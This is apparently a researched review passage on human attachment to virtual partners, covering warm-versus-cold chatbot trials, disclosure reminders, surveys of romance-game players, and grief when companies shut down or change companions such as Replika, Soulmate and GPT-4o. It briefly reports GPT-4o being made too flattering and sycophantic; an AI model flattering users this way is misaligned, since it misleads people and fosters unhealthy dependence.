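In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran two trials with 3,532 adults in the United Kingdom. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that made its replies more relationship-seeking, with more humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. In one trial, 2,026 people talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

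After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems than people who had talked to the colder ones. They also rated it 4.9 points higher on whether it really is conscious and has feelings, though most participants still didn't believe it is conscious. A single conversation with a warm version made no detectable difference a month later.

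This trial is the best evidence that a companion can change what people believe about AI, and it shows that people's impression of AI as conscious shifts more easily than their belief that it is. But the trial compared warm and cold versions, so cold replies could have caused some of the difference by making AI seem less conscious. It also doesn't show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or fades over the years some people spend with a partner.

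The result is compatible with Sentience Institute's flat figures, because most Americans who use a chatbot presumably do so for work, study or information, and don't spend every weekday with a model designed to befriend them. If more of them did, the national figures might change.

Like the people on the fiction forums, participants could become attached to the AI without becoming more convinced that anyone was there. Across all versions, their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, even as their feeling of connection and of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week.

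### Do reminders change anything?

New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. The idea is that people will become less attached if they remember that the chatbot can't feel human emotion. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that the evidence doesn't support this (described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*).

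Their first objection is that users already know their partner is a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment that supports this. Of the 509 people who saw no label, 98% knew they had been talking to a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. A label could therefore have informed only about ten of the 509. The participants were not in love with a companion, but someone who has chosen and named a chatbot partner is even less likely to need a label.

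A reminder that the partner isn't human corrects the belief that a person is on the other end, and may weaken the belief that it has feelings. It doesn't show that the user's own love or daily routine isn't real. One in five people in CIP's survey would rely on emotional support from AI even knowing that it isn't "genuine", so the AI's lack of feelings evidently wouldn't stop them.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could do harm. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it was meant to weaken. It could also hurt someone who feels that the chatbot is their only support, and the researchers fear that in extreme cases it might contribute to suicidal thoughts. These are reasonable predictions from other research, not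 results from a trial of reminders.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, takes nearly the opposite view. It acknowledges that a single notice may not prevent attachment, but suggests that companions may need limits on how they interact and repeated reminders, including during emotionally charged conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider those conversations a riskier time to interrupt. A trial could settle much of this disagreement by giving companion users reminders at random times, then measuring their distress and attachment.

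Zhang and Xie's interviews offer hints about what such a trial might find, because faults and content filters already remind users that they are talking to software. One woman "downgraded" ChatGPT from romantic partner to friend after a technical failure. A man whose Character AI friend forgot an injury they had invented said the lapse pulled him out of the moment and felt very uncomfortable. But unlike a printed reminder, a fault also takes away something the user valued, such as a shared memory.

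If reminders are meant to stop chatbots from misleading people, they may also address the wrong belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites a study in which people's answers on a general knowledge task shifted more when they considered the chatbot intelligent, while seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor. A user can know that her partner is a machine and still trust its judgement. In the persuasion experiment, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence, perhaps because they already knew it was a chatbot but didn't know its purpose.

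## What benefits and harms did surveys of scripted partners find?

Fieldwork and forum posts can show how a scripted partner helps or hurts somebody, but not how often. Psychologists and media researchers have tried to find out by questioning or testing roughly 3,000 people, most of them young women in Asia. They measured love for a character, loneliness, mood, spending and the wish to marry. But nearly all the researchers questioned each person only once, and few participants can have had the same partner for as long as Masano has had Rinko.

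### Are the players lonely?

The usual explanation for why people love a character is that they are lonely and need a substitute for human company. Media researchers call this the parasocial compensation hypothesis.

Koike and colleagues tested whether loneliness attracts people to the games. They showed 43 students at Doshisha University in Kyoto a short LovePlus video and asked how much they wanted to play. Neither loneliness, self-esteem nor life satisfaction predicted their answers. But the women in this small group had to answer as if they were male players, so the researchers ran a second study, in which 175 men and 106 women watched an advertisement for a game aimed at their own sex. This time lonelier students were slightly keener to play, with a correlation of 0.13. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation the two measures share, which is less than 2%.

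Students who expected a game to lift their mood were keener to play, with a correlation of 0.37. Those who thought it would teach them social and romantic skills were also keener, although the average student doubted that it would. When the researchers analysed loneliness, touch, voice and the two expected benefits together, only the expected lift in mood and the importance of the character's voice predicted the wish to play. But nobody in either study played a game, and the average wish to play in the second was 24 out of 100. These results show what makes an advertisement appeal to students, which may have little to do with why someone stays with a character for years.

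Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi (2025), in *Yearning for Love*, surveyed people who were already attached to characters in *Mystic Messenger*, a phone game that imitates a messaging app. Chatrooms with the male characters open every two or three hours over eleven days, and a player who misses one can buy it back with the game's currency. The researchers advertised the survey in fan communities on Reddit, Facebook and Amino in August 2022. They received 855 completed questionnaires and kept the 402 from adult women who had played in the previous six months. These women had been playing for two years on average, so this is one of the more useful surveys for judging long relationships.

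The questionnaire measured romantic loneliness with statements such as "I find myself wishing for someone with whom to share my life", and love for a character with items such as whether he would be the perfect romantic partner. The correlation between the two was −0.048, which is indistinguishable from zero, so it doesn't support the weak negative relationship described in the paper's abstract. With 402 respondents, the true correlation among such players is unlikely to be much above 0.05, so the survey didn't miss a strong link.

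Of these women, 62.4% were married or in a committed relationship. The single women were much lonelier, averaging 5.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.2 for partnered women. Yet both groups loved their character about equally, with single women scoring 5.21 and partnered women 5.23. These women were fans who talk about the game online, so the finding may not apply to other players.

Loneliness could still be a reason for starting to play. Everyone surveyed was already a player, so the survey can't show whether lonely women are more likely than other women to download the game. It also provides little information about lonely players who avoid fan communities.

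*Finding love in online games* (Gong and Huang, 2023), a survey of 615 Chinese otome players, found less encouraging results. All the players were single and under 30, according to *Social anxiety makes young women more prone to establishing in-game romantic relationships* (Hedrih, 2024). The more socially anxious women saw other people less and had a stronger sense of interacting with the characters. Women who saw other people more in real life also had a stronger sense of interacting with the characters, but the interaction was less romantic. Women who socialised more online had stronger romantic feelings for the characters.

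Social anxiety and romantic loneliness are different problems, and a woman can have one without the other, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. The link between online socialising and romance also fits what Giard saw, since fans who talk about a man every day encourage each other's feelings for him. Hedrih's headline overstates this evidence by saying that anxiety "makes" women prone to such romances. The article itself warns that the survey can't show cause and effect.

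### Does playing improve people's mood?

In *Virtually in love*, Koike, Loughnan and Stanton (2023) measured women's mood before and after they played. Their three laboratory studies involved 61, 104 and 78 heterosexual women who were new to the game. Each woman spent about 35 minutes playing the first two episodes on her phone. In the first study, the heroine was stranded on a tropical island with a man called Clyde. In the other two, she met Chris at university. The women then rated how far the male character seemed able to think and feel, how authentic the relationship felt, and whether they would want to date him if he were real.

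Women who attributed more human traits to the character (anthropomorphism) found the relationship more authentic, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.53. Authenticity scores averaged between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 7. Half an hour of pre-written dialogue evidently gave many of them some sense of connection.

Women who found their relationship with Chris more authentic did better on positive feelings, such as happiness and excitement, than the others, but they tended to keep their good mood rather than improve it. The average score for positive feelings fell in all three studies, by between 0.13 and 0.26 points on a five-point scale. In the second study, the correlation implies that a woman who found the relationship more authentic than about five in six of the others did would finish roughly as cheerful as she had started. A woman who found it less authentic than five in six did would finish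 about 0.3 points lower.

Negative feelings such as stress and loneliness fell too, by 0.15 to 0.36 points, but they fell about as much in women who felt little for the character. The studies had no control group, so we can't tell whether another half-hour activity, such as reading a magazine, would have relaxed people just as well.

Anthropomorphism, or seeing the character as human, had almost no overall relation to positive mood, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.07. Koike and colleagues did find an indirect link through authenticity. When they pooled the three samples, women who scored one standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on authenticity, and each standard deviation of authenticity went with 0.34 standard deviations of better mood. Multiplied together, these give an indirect link of about 0.15. But among women who found the relationship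 equally authentic, each standard deviation of anthropomorphism went with 0.11 standard deviations of worse mood, which nearly cancels the indirect link. This kind of analysis is common in research on virtual partners, and a headline that reports only one path can give a wrong impression of the overall relation.

We also can't learn much about a relationship that lasts for years from 35 minutes of first-time play. A new player has no daily routine with the character, no merchandise and no friends who love him too, and she hasn't had time to get bored. Gao, Guo and You (2025), in *Parasocial Interactions in Otome Games*, interviewed 25 Chinese women who had played for more than two and a half years on average, and 20 of them had taken breaks or switched games. They blamed slow updates, repetitive tasks and characters who changed or appeared less often. One woman stopped playing a game she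 had been deeply immersed in because it had gone two years without new content.

The same women reported benefits that a laboratory session would miss. One told Gao and colleagues that her character's presence in the game had considerably eased her severe depression. Another often imagined how her partner would handle her own problems, and thought of him as a mentor. A third checked her phone as soon as she got home, and said that knowing he was there made her feel secure because he would never betray or leave her. These reports are worth taking seriously, but the researchers chose the women because they had posted popular pictures or videos about otome games, which players made miserable by the games would be unlikely to do.

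Larger groups of players describe the attraction in similar terms. In *He will always love me*, Zhao and Bowman (2026) analysed 293 written answers from Chinese otome players and found that authentic romance was the most common of six themes. Players often described a boyfriend who responded to their feelings and gave them support and affection, even though his lines were written in advance. Players rarely connected these descriptions with the game's mechanics, and their answers differed little from one popular game to another. The answers show what players value in the games, but not whether the games make them better off.

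*True love in the virtual world* (Lu, 2024) measured well-being directly in an online survey of women who play otome games on their phones. Women with stronger romantic attachments to a character reported more pleasure and a greater sense of meaning in life. Calmer love, based on closeness and commitment, was more strongly associated with meaning than passion was. That is encouraging for long relationships, in which passion usually fades. But women who were already content may find it easier to enjoy a game, and women who stopped enjoying it had probably quit before the survey.

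### Do scripted partners replace real ones?

Koike and colleagues looked for short-term displacement in their last laboratory study. After 78 single women had played the game with Chris, each spent five minutes talking to an attractive man about her ideal holiday. Two observers who didn't know the hypothesis watched the recordings and rated how flirtatious, happy and relaxed each woman was. Women who had felt more for Chris behaved no differently towards the real man than women who had felt less.

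This research is weak evidence that alarm about virtual lovers may be misplaced, though Hiroshima University, where Koike works, presents it as early evidence of that. All 78 women had played, so the study can't show whether playing changes how women treat men. The sample could also easily have missed a modest effect, and the two observers agreed only moderately. Above all, someone who gives up on dating because of a character presumably does so over months or years, not within five minutes of meeting him. The researchers suggest that a more realistic game might have more influence than one with largely static cartoon characters.

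*Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of people with established virtual partners by Jia-Lin Zhao and colleagues. Although the title refers to AI lovers, the researchers first recruited players of romance games such as *Light and Night* and *Mr. Love: Queen's Choice*, who then passed the survey on to others. Between December 2023 and February 2024, 182 men and 321 women in China responded, all of whom had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year.

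People who spent more time with their character felt closer to the character, enjoyed the relationship more, found it more authentic and felt more competent in it. Those who felt close to the character and found the relationship authentic were less interested in marrying a real person, but those who felt happy and competent with the character had more favourable attitudes to marriage and more confidence that they could get married. The researchers had expected people who became immersed in the games to care less about social norms, but these people were more likely to endorse traditional norms about marriage, possibly because many of the games' love stories are traditional.

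So the same relationship could discourage marriage by meeting a need for closeness and encourage it by building confidence. Dolan gives the direction of these paths but not their size, so we can't tell which is stronger. The link between closeness and less interest in marriage was particularly clear among men. That might reflect a difference between the sexes, but men and women may also have been playing different games. *Light and Night* is for women, while *VR Kanojo*, another game the researchers recruited from, offers a virtual girlfriend. Someone's intention to marry may also change when they meet a person they like.

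A character may also affect what people expect from a real partner. RADII's *Scientists Against Dating Sims Becomes Public Controversy* reports on a study by Chinese media researchers of 636 otome players. Players with more intense virtual relationships tended to have unrealistic hopes for real romance. When a popular science outlet publicised the finding, players protested.

The women Gao and colleagues interviewed would probably have protested too. Nineteen of the 25 thought the games had a positive but limited influence on their dating, and six thought they had no influence. They said they avoided projecting a character's traits onto real men. One had become less afraid of love after seeing it portrayed in a game. But 23 of the 25 were single at the time, so only two could test these beliefs in a current relationship.

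People are often poor judges of what influences them, which is a reason to prefer the survey of 636 players. But women who already hope for a perfect romance may be the ones who become most attached to a perfect man in a game. It is also unclear which hopes count as unrealistic. Gao's interviewees said they now valued equality, respect and trust more. If a woman turns down a disrespectful man because a scripted one treated her better, she may stay single for longer and still be better off.

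### Why one survey can't show which came first

A small example shows why it's so hard to tell whether virtual partners make people single or single people seek virtual partners. Imagine a survey of 1,000 young adults with these results:

| | Single | In a relationship | Share single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a virtual partner | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Has no virtual partner | 450 | 450 | 50% |

People with a virtual partner are clearly more likely to be single. But two quite different histories could have produced this table.

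In one possible history, 100 people took up a virtual partner five years ago. Half were single and half were in a relationship, as among everyone else. The virtual partners then caused 20 of the 50 couples to break up, so 70 of the users are now single and 30 are in a relationship. Without virtual partners, 20 more of the users would still be in a relationship.

In the other history, the games ended no relationships. There were always 520 single people and 480 in a relationship. Of the single people, 70 (about 13%) took up a virtual partner, as did 30 (about 6%) of those in a relationship. The survey results are the same, but banning the games would not have saved any relationships.

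A larger sample wouldn't help, because a survey of a million people could produce the same percentages under either history. Asking people about their past would help a little, but they may misremember why a relationship ended. A third factor could also be responsible. Shyness, for example, might make someone more likely both to be single and to enjoy a partner who can't reject them.

The actual surveys also mostly lack non-players, the bottom row of the table. Jia-Lin Zhao's team, Gong and Huang, and Buhleier and colleagues questioned only players, so they compared more attached players with less attached ones. Like the fieldworkers, they missed most of the people who had quit, including any who stopped because they had met someone or because the game was ruining their relationship.

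More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. Koike and colleagues tried reversing their model, so that a feeling of authenticity led people to see the character as human. The reversed model did not reproduce the link with positive mood, which they took as some support for the original order. But the women had answered all the questions about the character at the same time, after playing, so their answers can't show which feeling came first. The researchers accept that they haven't firmly established cause, and recommend an experiment that varies how human the character seems and includes a control group.

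Random assignment would solve much of this, and researchers have already used it to study chatbots. For scripted partners, they could assign some students to play a romance game every day for a month and others to play a different game. They can't assign anyone to love a character for ten years, so the best practical way to study long attachments would be to survey a large group of people before they start playing, then follow everyone for years, including those who quit. If virtual partners cause breakups, couples in which one person starts playing should separate more often than similar couples in which neither does. But someone might start playing because their relationship was already failing, so researchers would also need to measure how happy the couples were beforehand.

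### Do lonely or devoted players spend more?

A company could exploit a player's loneliness even if the game didn't cause it. Players have spent large sums on characters. Buhleier and colleagues mention a Chinese woman who paid for an LED advertisement worth more than $39,000 for her "boyfriend" in *Mr. Love: Queen's Choice*.

Ordinary players spend far less. About 70% of the 402 women in the *Mystic Messenger* survey had spent money on the game, and 12% had spent more than 100 dollars. Lonelier women were slightly less likely to have paid (correlation −0.13), and love for a character didn't predict whether a woman had paid. Buhleier and colleagues suggest that women with a partner at home might pay to save time, because the game otherwise requires attention every few hours.

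Among the women who did pay, however, love and loneliness varied with the amount spent. Women who had spent at least 150 dollars loved their character more than those who had spent between 5 and 150 dollars, by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Women who had spent between 50 and 150 dollars were about 0.6 points lonelier than those who had spent less than 5. So love and loneliness may have little effect on whether a player buys something and more on how much she spends. But spending could also increase love, since the money buys more scenes with the character.

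These figures may understate the problem in other games, because *Mystic Messenger* players can earn the currency fairly easily by joining the daily chats. It is also a single-player game, without the competitive rankings Giard described in other phone games. Fans' spending on merchandise such as blind goods is a separate matter.

Gong and Huang found that women with stronger romantic feelings for a character had a stronger intention to buy things in the game. Buhleier and colleagues asked about money already spent, which is a better guide to harm than intention. Still, Gong and Huang's results raise a concern about vulnerable players. Socially anxious women had a stronger sense of interacting with the characters, which was linked to romantic feelings, which were in turn linked to plans to spend. The survey can't establish that each link is causal, but if each one is, a studio that makes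 its characters more lovable will earn some of its extra income from socially anxious women.

Heavy spending may also weaken the attachment that prompted it. Gao and colleagues observe that players who buy too much start to see their lover as a commodity, which is hard to reconcile with pure love.

### Do romance games lower Japan's birth rate?

Some people fear that virtual partners reduce the birth rate by keeping people from marrying. Few children in Japan are born to unmarried parents, so anything that prevented many marriages would probably reduce births. The surveys don't establish whether the games keep people from marrying, but the claim that they prevent enough marriages to affect a whole country's birth rate is much less plausible.

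Dating simulations can't have started Japan's fertility decline, because the rate fell below the level needed to keep the population stable in the mid-1970s, before studios had made any. The rate then reached a low of 1.26 children per woman in 2005 and recovered to 1.45 by 2015, a decade that included the whole LovePlus boom, before falling again. The games could still have had a small effect that other changes hid.

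There are also too few players to explain much of the fall in Japan's births. Galbraith estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 devoted players in Japan regularly bought erotic computer games. If all 300,000 would otherwise have had 1.5 children each, and had none because of the games, there would be 450,000 fewer children. Over 30 years of adult life, that is 15,000 a year, or about 1.4% of the 1.07 million births in Japan in 2010. Annual births had fallen by about a million since 1973, so even under this extreme assumption the games would account for only 1.5% of the fall. The real effect must be much smaller, since some players, such as Galbraith's guide Ataru, also date women.

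Women who play otome games would add to the total, but nobody has a good count of them. Even if Japan had three million players of both sexes, and one in ten gave up having a family because of a character, the loss would again be 15,000 births a year, or about 2% of the births in 2024. To have a large effect, the games would need a huge audience and a strong influence on most of it. Most of the women in the *Mystic Messenger* survey had a partner, which gives no sign of such an influence.

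Only one of these studies covered players' wish to have children, and it concerned a different kind of game. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires*, surveyed 612 people who play *Chinese Parents*, a scripted simulation of family life. They found no direct link between how absorbed players were in the game and how much they wanted children, but they did find an indirect link through players' emotional bonds with the characters. Yuan and colleagues argue that caring for a virtual family could either awaken the wish for a real one or partly satisfy it. As in the surveys of romance games, they questioned people only once, so the wish for children could have shaped how players felt about the characters.

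In the country as a whole, too, the fall in marriage may have contributed to the games' popularity rather than resulted from it. If Giard is right that the market in imaginary romance grew because recession left more people single, getting rid of the games would not give anyone the secure job or the partner they lacked before they started playing.

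## What happens when a company ends or changes the partner?

Someone who lives with a virtual partner for years usually depends on a company that can stop supporting it. The risk is fairly small for LovePlus players because the whole game is on a cartridge that works as long as the console does. When Konami stopped updating Kosaki's version, he could no longer expect new scenes but could still have played the old ones. A phone game that needs the studio's servers can disappear altogether, although the merchandise and the other fans remain. A language-model companion can also disappear, or the company can change how it behaves overnight.

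### Akihiko Kondo after Gatebox

Akihiko Kondo had loved the virtual singer Hatsune Miku for about ten years before he married her. WTVR's *Beyond dimensions* (2018), a syndicated CNN report, says that an older female colleague had bullied him at work and he became depressed. He took leave and stayed in his room all day watching videos of Miku. Boing Boing's *Fictosexual man who married a hologram can no longer speak with wife* (2022) quotes a Japanese newspaper's account of his recovery, which did not require Miku to answer him: he listened to her songs like lullabies, began to sleep well, and was eventually able to go out again and return to work.

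Gatebox's glass capsule later let Kondo talk to a projection of Miku. It could give simple greetings and switch the lights on and off, but it sometimes broke down. Kondo still valued it, and told CNN that he used different facial expressions when he talked to her. He married her in front of 39 people in early November 2018. The Star's *'Fictosexual' man's marriage to a hologram bride hits a technological roadblock* (2022) includes a press photograph dated 10 November and taken "a week after marrying her". According to the German broadcaster DW, the venue asked him not to share pictures on social media because it feared for its reputation.

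Gatebox ended support for the projection in March 2020. According to Neatorama's *Man Who Married Virtual Character Loses Her Hologram* (2022), the company said this was a limited production model that had run its course. Kondo could therefore talk to the projection for about 16 months after the wedding, not the four years Boing Boing's article implies.

He now has a life-size doll of Miku at home and still talks to her, though the doll doesn't reply. He described the relationship as 15 years old in Orato's *Man enjoys years-long relationship with computer-generated hologram* (2024), so he evidently doesn't think it ended with the Gatebox service. He also founded an association for fictosexuals, which campaigns against discrimination.

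Kondo lost a way of talking to Miku, but not the character he had fallen in love with, because her songs, her image and her other fans didn't depend on Gatebox. Someone who had first met Miku through the capsule might have lost much more. Kondo is also only one man, with an unusually public commitment, and reporters have had little reason to look for Gatebox owners who simply put the capsule away.

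### The closing of Soulmate

Soulmate, an app for creating language-model companions, shut down in September 2023. Users had about a week's warning, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours. She surveyed 60 users, according to the university.

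One user, called Mike in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, had created a companion named Anne. He told Banks, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." A few users were only disappointed, but many described the closure as the actual or metaphorical loss of a person. They knew the chatbot wasn't human but said their feelings about the connection were real.

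*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that how users coped depended partly on what they thought the companion was. Users who saw it as something portable, such as a personality, might try to "reincarnate" it on another service. Those who thought it existed only in Soulmate grieved its death as permanent.

Banks surveyed Soulmate users while they were losing their companions, so their answers don't depend on memory. But users who felt little about the loss were unlikely to respond to a request on a Soulmate forum, and the survey didn't measure how respondents felt a year later.

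No study has compared these losses directly with the loss of a scripted partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a survey that asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite game character at about 55. They expected to be nearly as disappointed about losing the game character as about losing the Replika, and the difference could be due to chance.

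However, the comparison favours Replika, because about half of these people saw their Replika as a romantic partner, while the game character only had to be one they liked. The researchers also recruited them from Replika's online communities. If they had asked otome players who hold weddings for a character, the game character might well have scored higher.

### Replika after February 2023

Many Replika users reacted as if their companion had died when the app's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play, even though the app stayed open. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka responded by removing the feature for all users, including adults outside Italy. Companions that had exchanged sexual messages with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject."

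Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, on 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After Replika removed erotic role-play, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Since people were posting more overall, the share of negative posts is a better measure, and judging from their figures, it rose from about 25% to 38%. It didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused the increase, rather than the season or a general dislike of updates.

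*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later, larger study by De Freitas's team, covering 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. The share of Replika posts that were negative rose from 13% to 38%. The starting figure is lower than in the earlier study, probably because the posts were sorted differently, but both studies found a large increase. About 20% of posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". These terms suggest distress but can't establish that someone was ill.

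Some of the anger must have been about money, because Luka had taken away part of what subscribers had paid for. Replika had 250,000 paying subscribers, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), and the $69.99 annual fee let them designate the chatbot as a romantic partner.

De Freitas and colleagues think the grief arose because users no longer recognised their companion. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by their morality and personality than by their memories, including when a relative has dementia. A Replika that kept its name and face but refused its user's affection could therefore seem like a stranger. If this is right, a company could cause the same grief by adding a feature that made the companion colder.

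Writers can change a scripted character too, and some of the otome players Gao interviewed had stopped playing for this reason. But new episodes don't usually alter the old ones. A player who dislikes how a character has changed can reread the scenes where she fell in love with him, or imagine a different continuation. A Replika user can reread old chats, but new replies come from whatever version the company is running.

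### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some people formed romantic relationships with characters they had created in GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT from May 2024, although OpenAI never sold it as a companion. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

Within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had improved personalities and more settings for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also acknowledged that losing the model would "feel frustrating for some users".

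The 0.1% figure makes the group seem smaller than it was. It equals 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Most ChatGPT users also paid nothing and couldn't choose GPT-4o, so its share among users who could must have been higher.

Among the Reddit posts about ChatGPT that De Freitas's team studied, the share that were negative rose from 20% to 33% after the August change, about half the increase for Replika. The smaller increase makes sense, since far fewer people use ChatGPT for romance. But users of both products said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

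Lai read 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user who called the companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had lost a writing partner or objected to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. This group is small, but it suggests that people were angry about how OpenAI made the change as well as about the change itself.

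In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) found a similar mixture of motives in a much larger collection of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten each, so they show what committed campaigners thought rather than how many people were grieving. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu compared only part of its sorting with a person's.

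GPT-4o had also changed while it was still available. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update because it made the model too flattering. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Someone confiding in a companion could therefore get a reply from an unfamiliar model.

OpenAI said users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user who moved a companion to GPT-5.1 on the day OpenAI retired GPT-4o would have had to move it again 26 days later.

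### Rebuilding a companion elsewhere

Moving to another service may not save a companion that a company ends or changes. The user can copy the character's description and the old conversations, but the model normally stays on the company's computers. A different model given the same description will assign different probabilities to each next word, so the rebuilt companion may have a record that its user hates thunderstorms and still comfort her in a way that feels wrong.

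Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before its retirement. OpenAI continued to offer the model through its API, which programmers use to build their own applications. But Wu points out that on 17 February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A companion that took shape in the summer of 2025 would therefore have to run on an older model.

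Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people on five Reddit forums respond to such losses, and closely read about 800 posts. Many users treated the companion as separate from the service it ran on. One wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid" (a companion app). Another user had "partially" reincarnated a companion on Google's Gemini. For these users, a language-model companion survived a change of company much as Miku survived the end of the Gatebox service.

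Others couldn't accept the copy. One user kept loading archived conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final more often reflected on the relationship and moved on. Nobody has counted how many attempts to rebuild a companion succeed, and forum posts may underrepresent the successes.

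A case from China is especially useful for comparing the two kinds of partner, because it involves the same character in both forms. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, used ByteDance's Doubao app to make a chatbot version of Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, and talked to him for about two years. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* reports that she credited him with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Doubao ended its companion feature on 15 July 2026, when new Chinese rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect.

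The scripted Scaramouche was still in the game, but that wasn't enough for Li. She created similar chatbots on other platforms and looked for traces of him in every conversation, but none of the chatbots matched him.

So someone attached to a particular chatbot version of a character can lose that version even if the character survives. An otome player's own version of a man exists mostly in her imagination, where no studio can delete it. Li's version existed partly in Doubao's model and in two years of replies to her, and ByteDance could switch it off. That is probably why she lost more than Kondo did, although both loved a character who still existed.

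Users also try to keep a companion stable without leaving the service. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions for how the companion should behave so that the relationship survives model updates. The study draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Such instructions can restore a nickname or a habit of speech, but not the old model. Four people with AI companions told Semafor, for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, that OpenAI's newer models don't communicate in the same way.

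### What would soften the loss?

Lai suggests that companies offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Giving users more notice would be simpler. Soulmate's users got about a week's notice, and GPT-4o's got 15 days in 2026. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of not giving the "plenty of notice" it had promised.

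Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye and save what they can. Li spent her last day with Scaramouche revisiting shared memories, such as watching fireworks, and she had already saved screenshots of their chats. But notice doesn't prevent grief or protest. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the February 2026 retirement, which users had been warned about, rather than after the sudden removal the previous August. Because a warning also gives people time to organise, the number of posts is a poor guide to how upset they were.

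A company can easily let users export their chats, which at least leaves them with a record. Helping them move the companion is harder. Doubao gave users three months to transfer their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, whereas Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature immediately. One Doubao user, Tang, gave up on Maoxiang because it showed ads and her characters easily broke character. Export could also prolong the cycle of failed repairs that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, so a company that offers it should be honest about how closely a copy is likely to resemble the original.

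If a company kept the old model available, users would keep most of what they now lose. Luka and OpenAI both restored an earlier version after protests, so this is possible, at least for a while. OpenAI argues that retiring old models lets it concentrate on those most people use. A company could instead publish the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that users could run it themselves. It would then be impossible to take the model away or to reliably correct its faults, which in GPT-4o's case included the flattery that had made some people fond of it.

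Preserving a companion isn't always good for its user. Chen, another Doubao user, had modelled a chatbot on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She found that it made her cling to the past, but when it closed she was grief-stricken and paid to create another. The Italian and Chinese authorities intervened to prevent harm, and requiring companies to keep every companion running would make such interventions harder. Authorities can still restrict a product without cutting off its existing users overnight.

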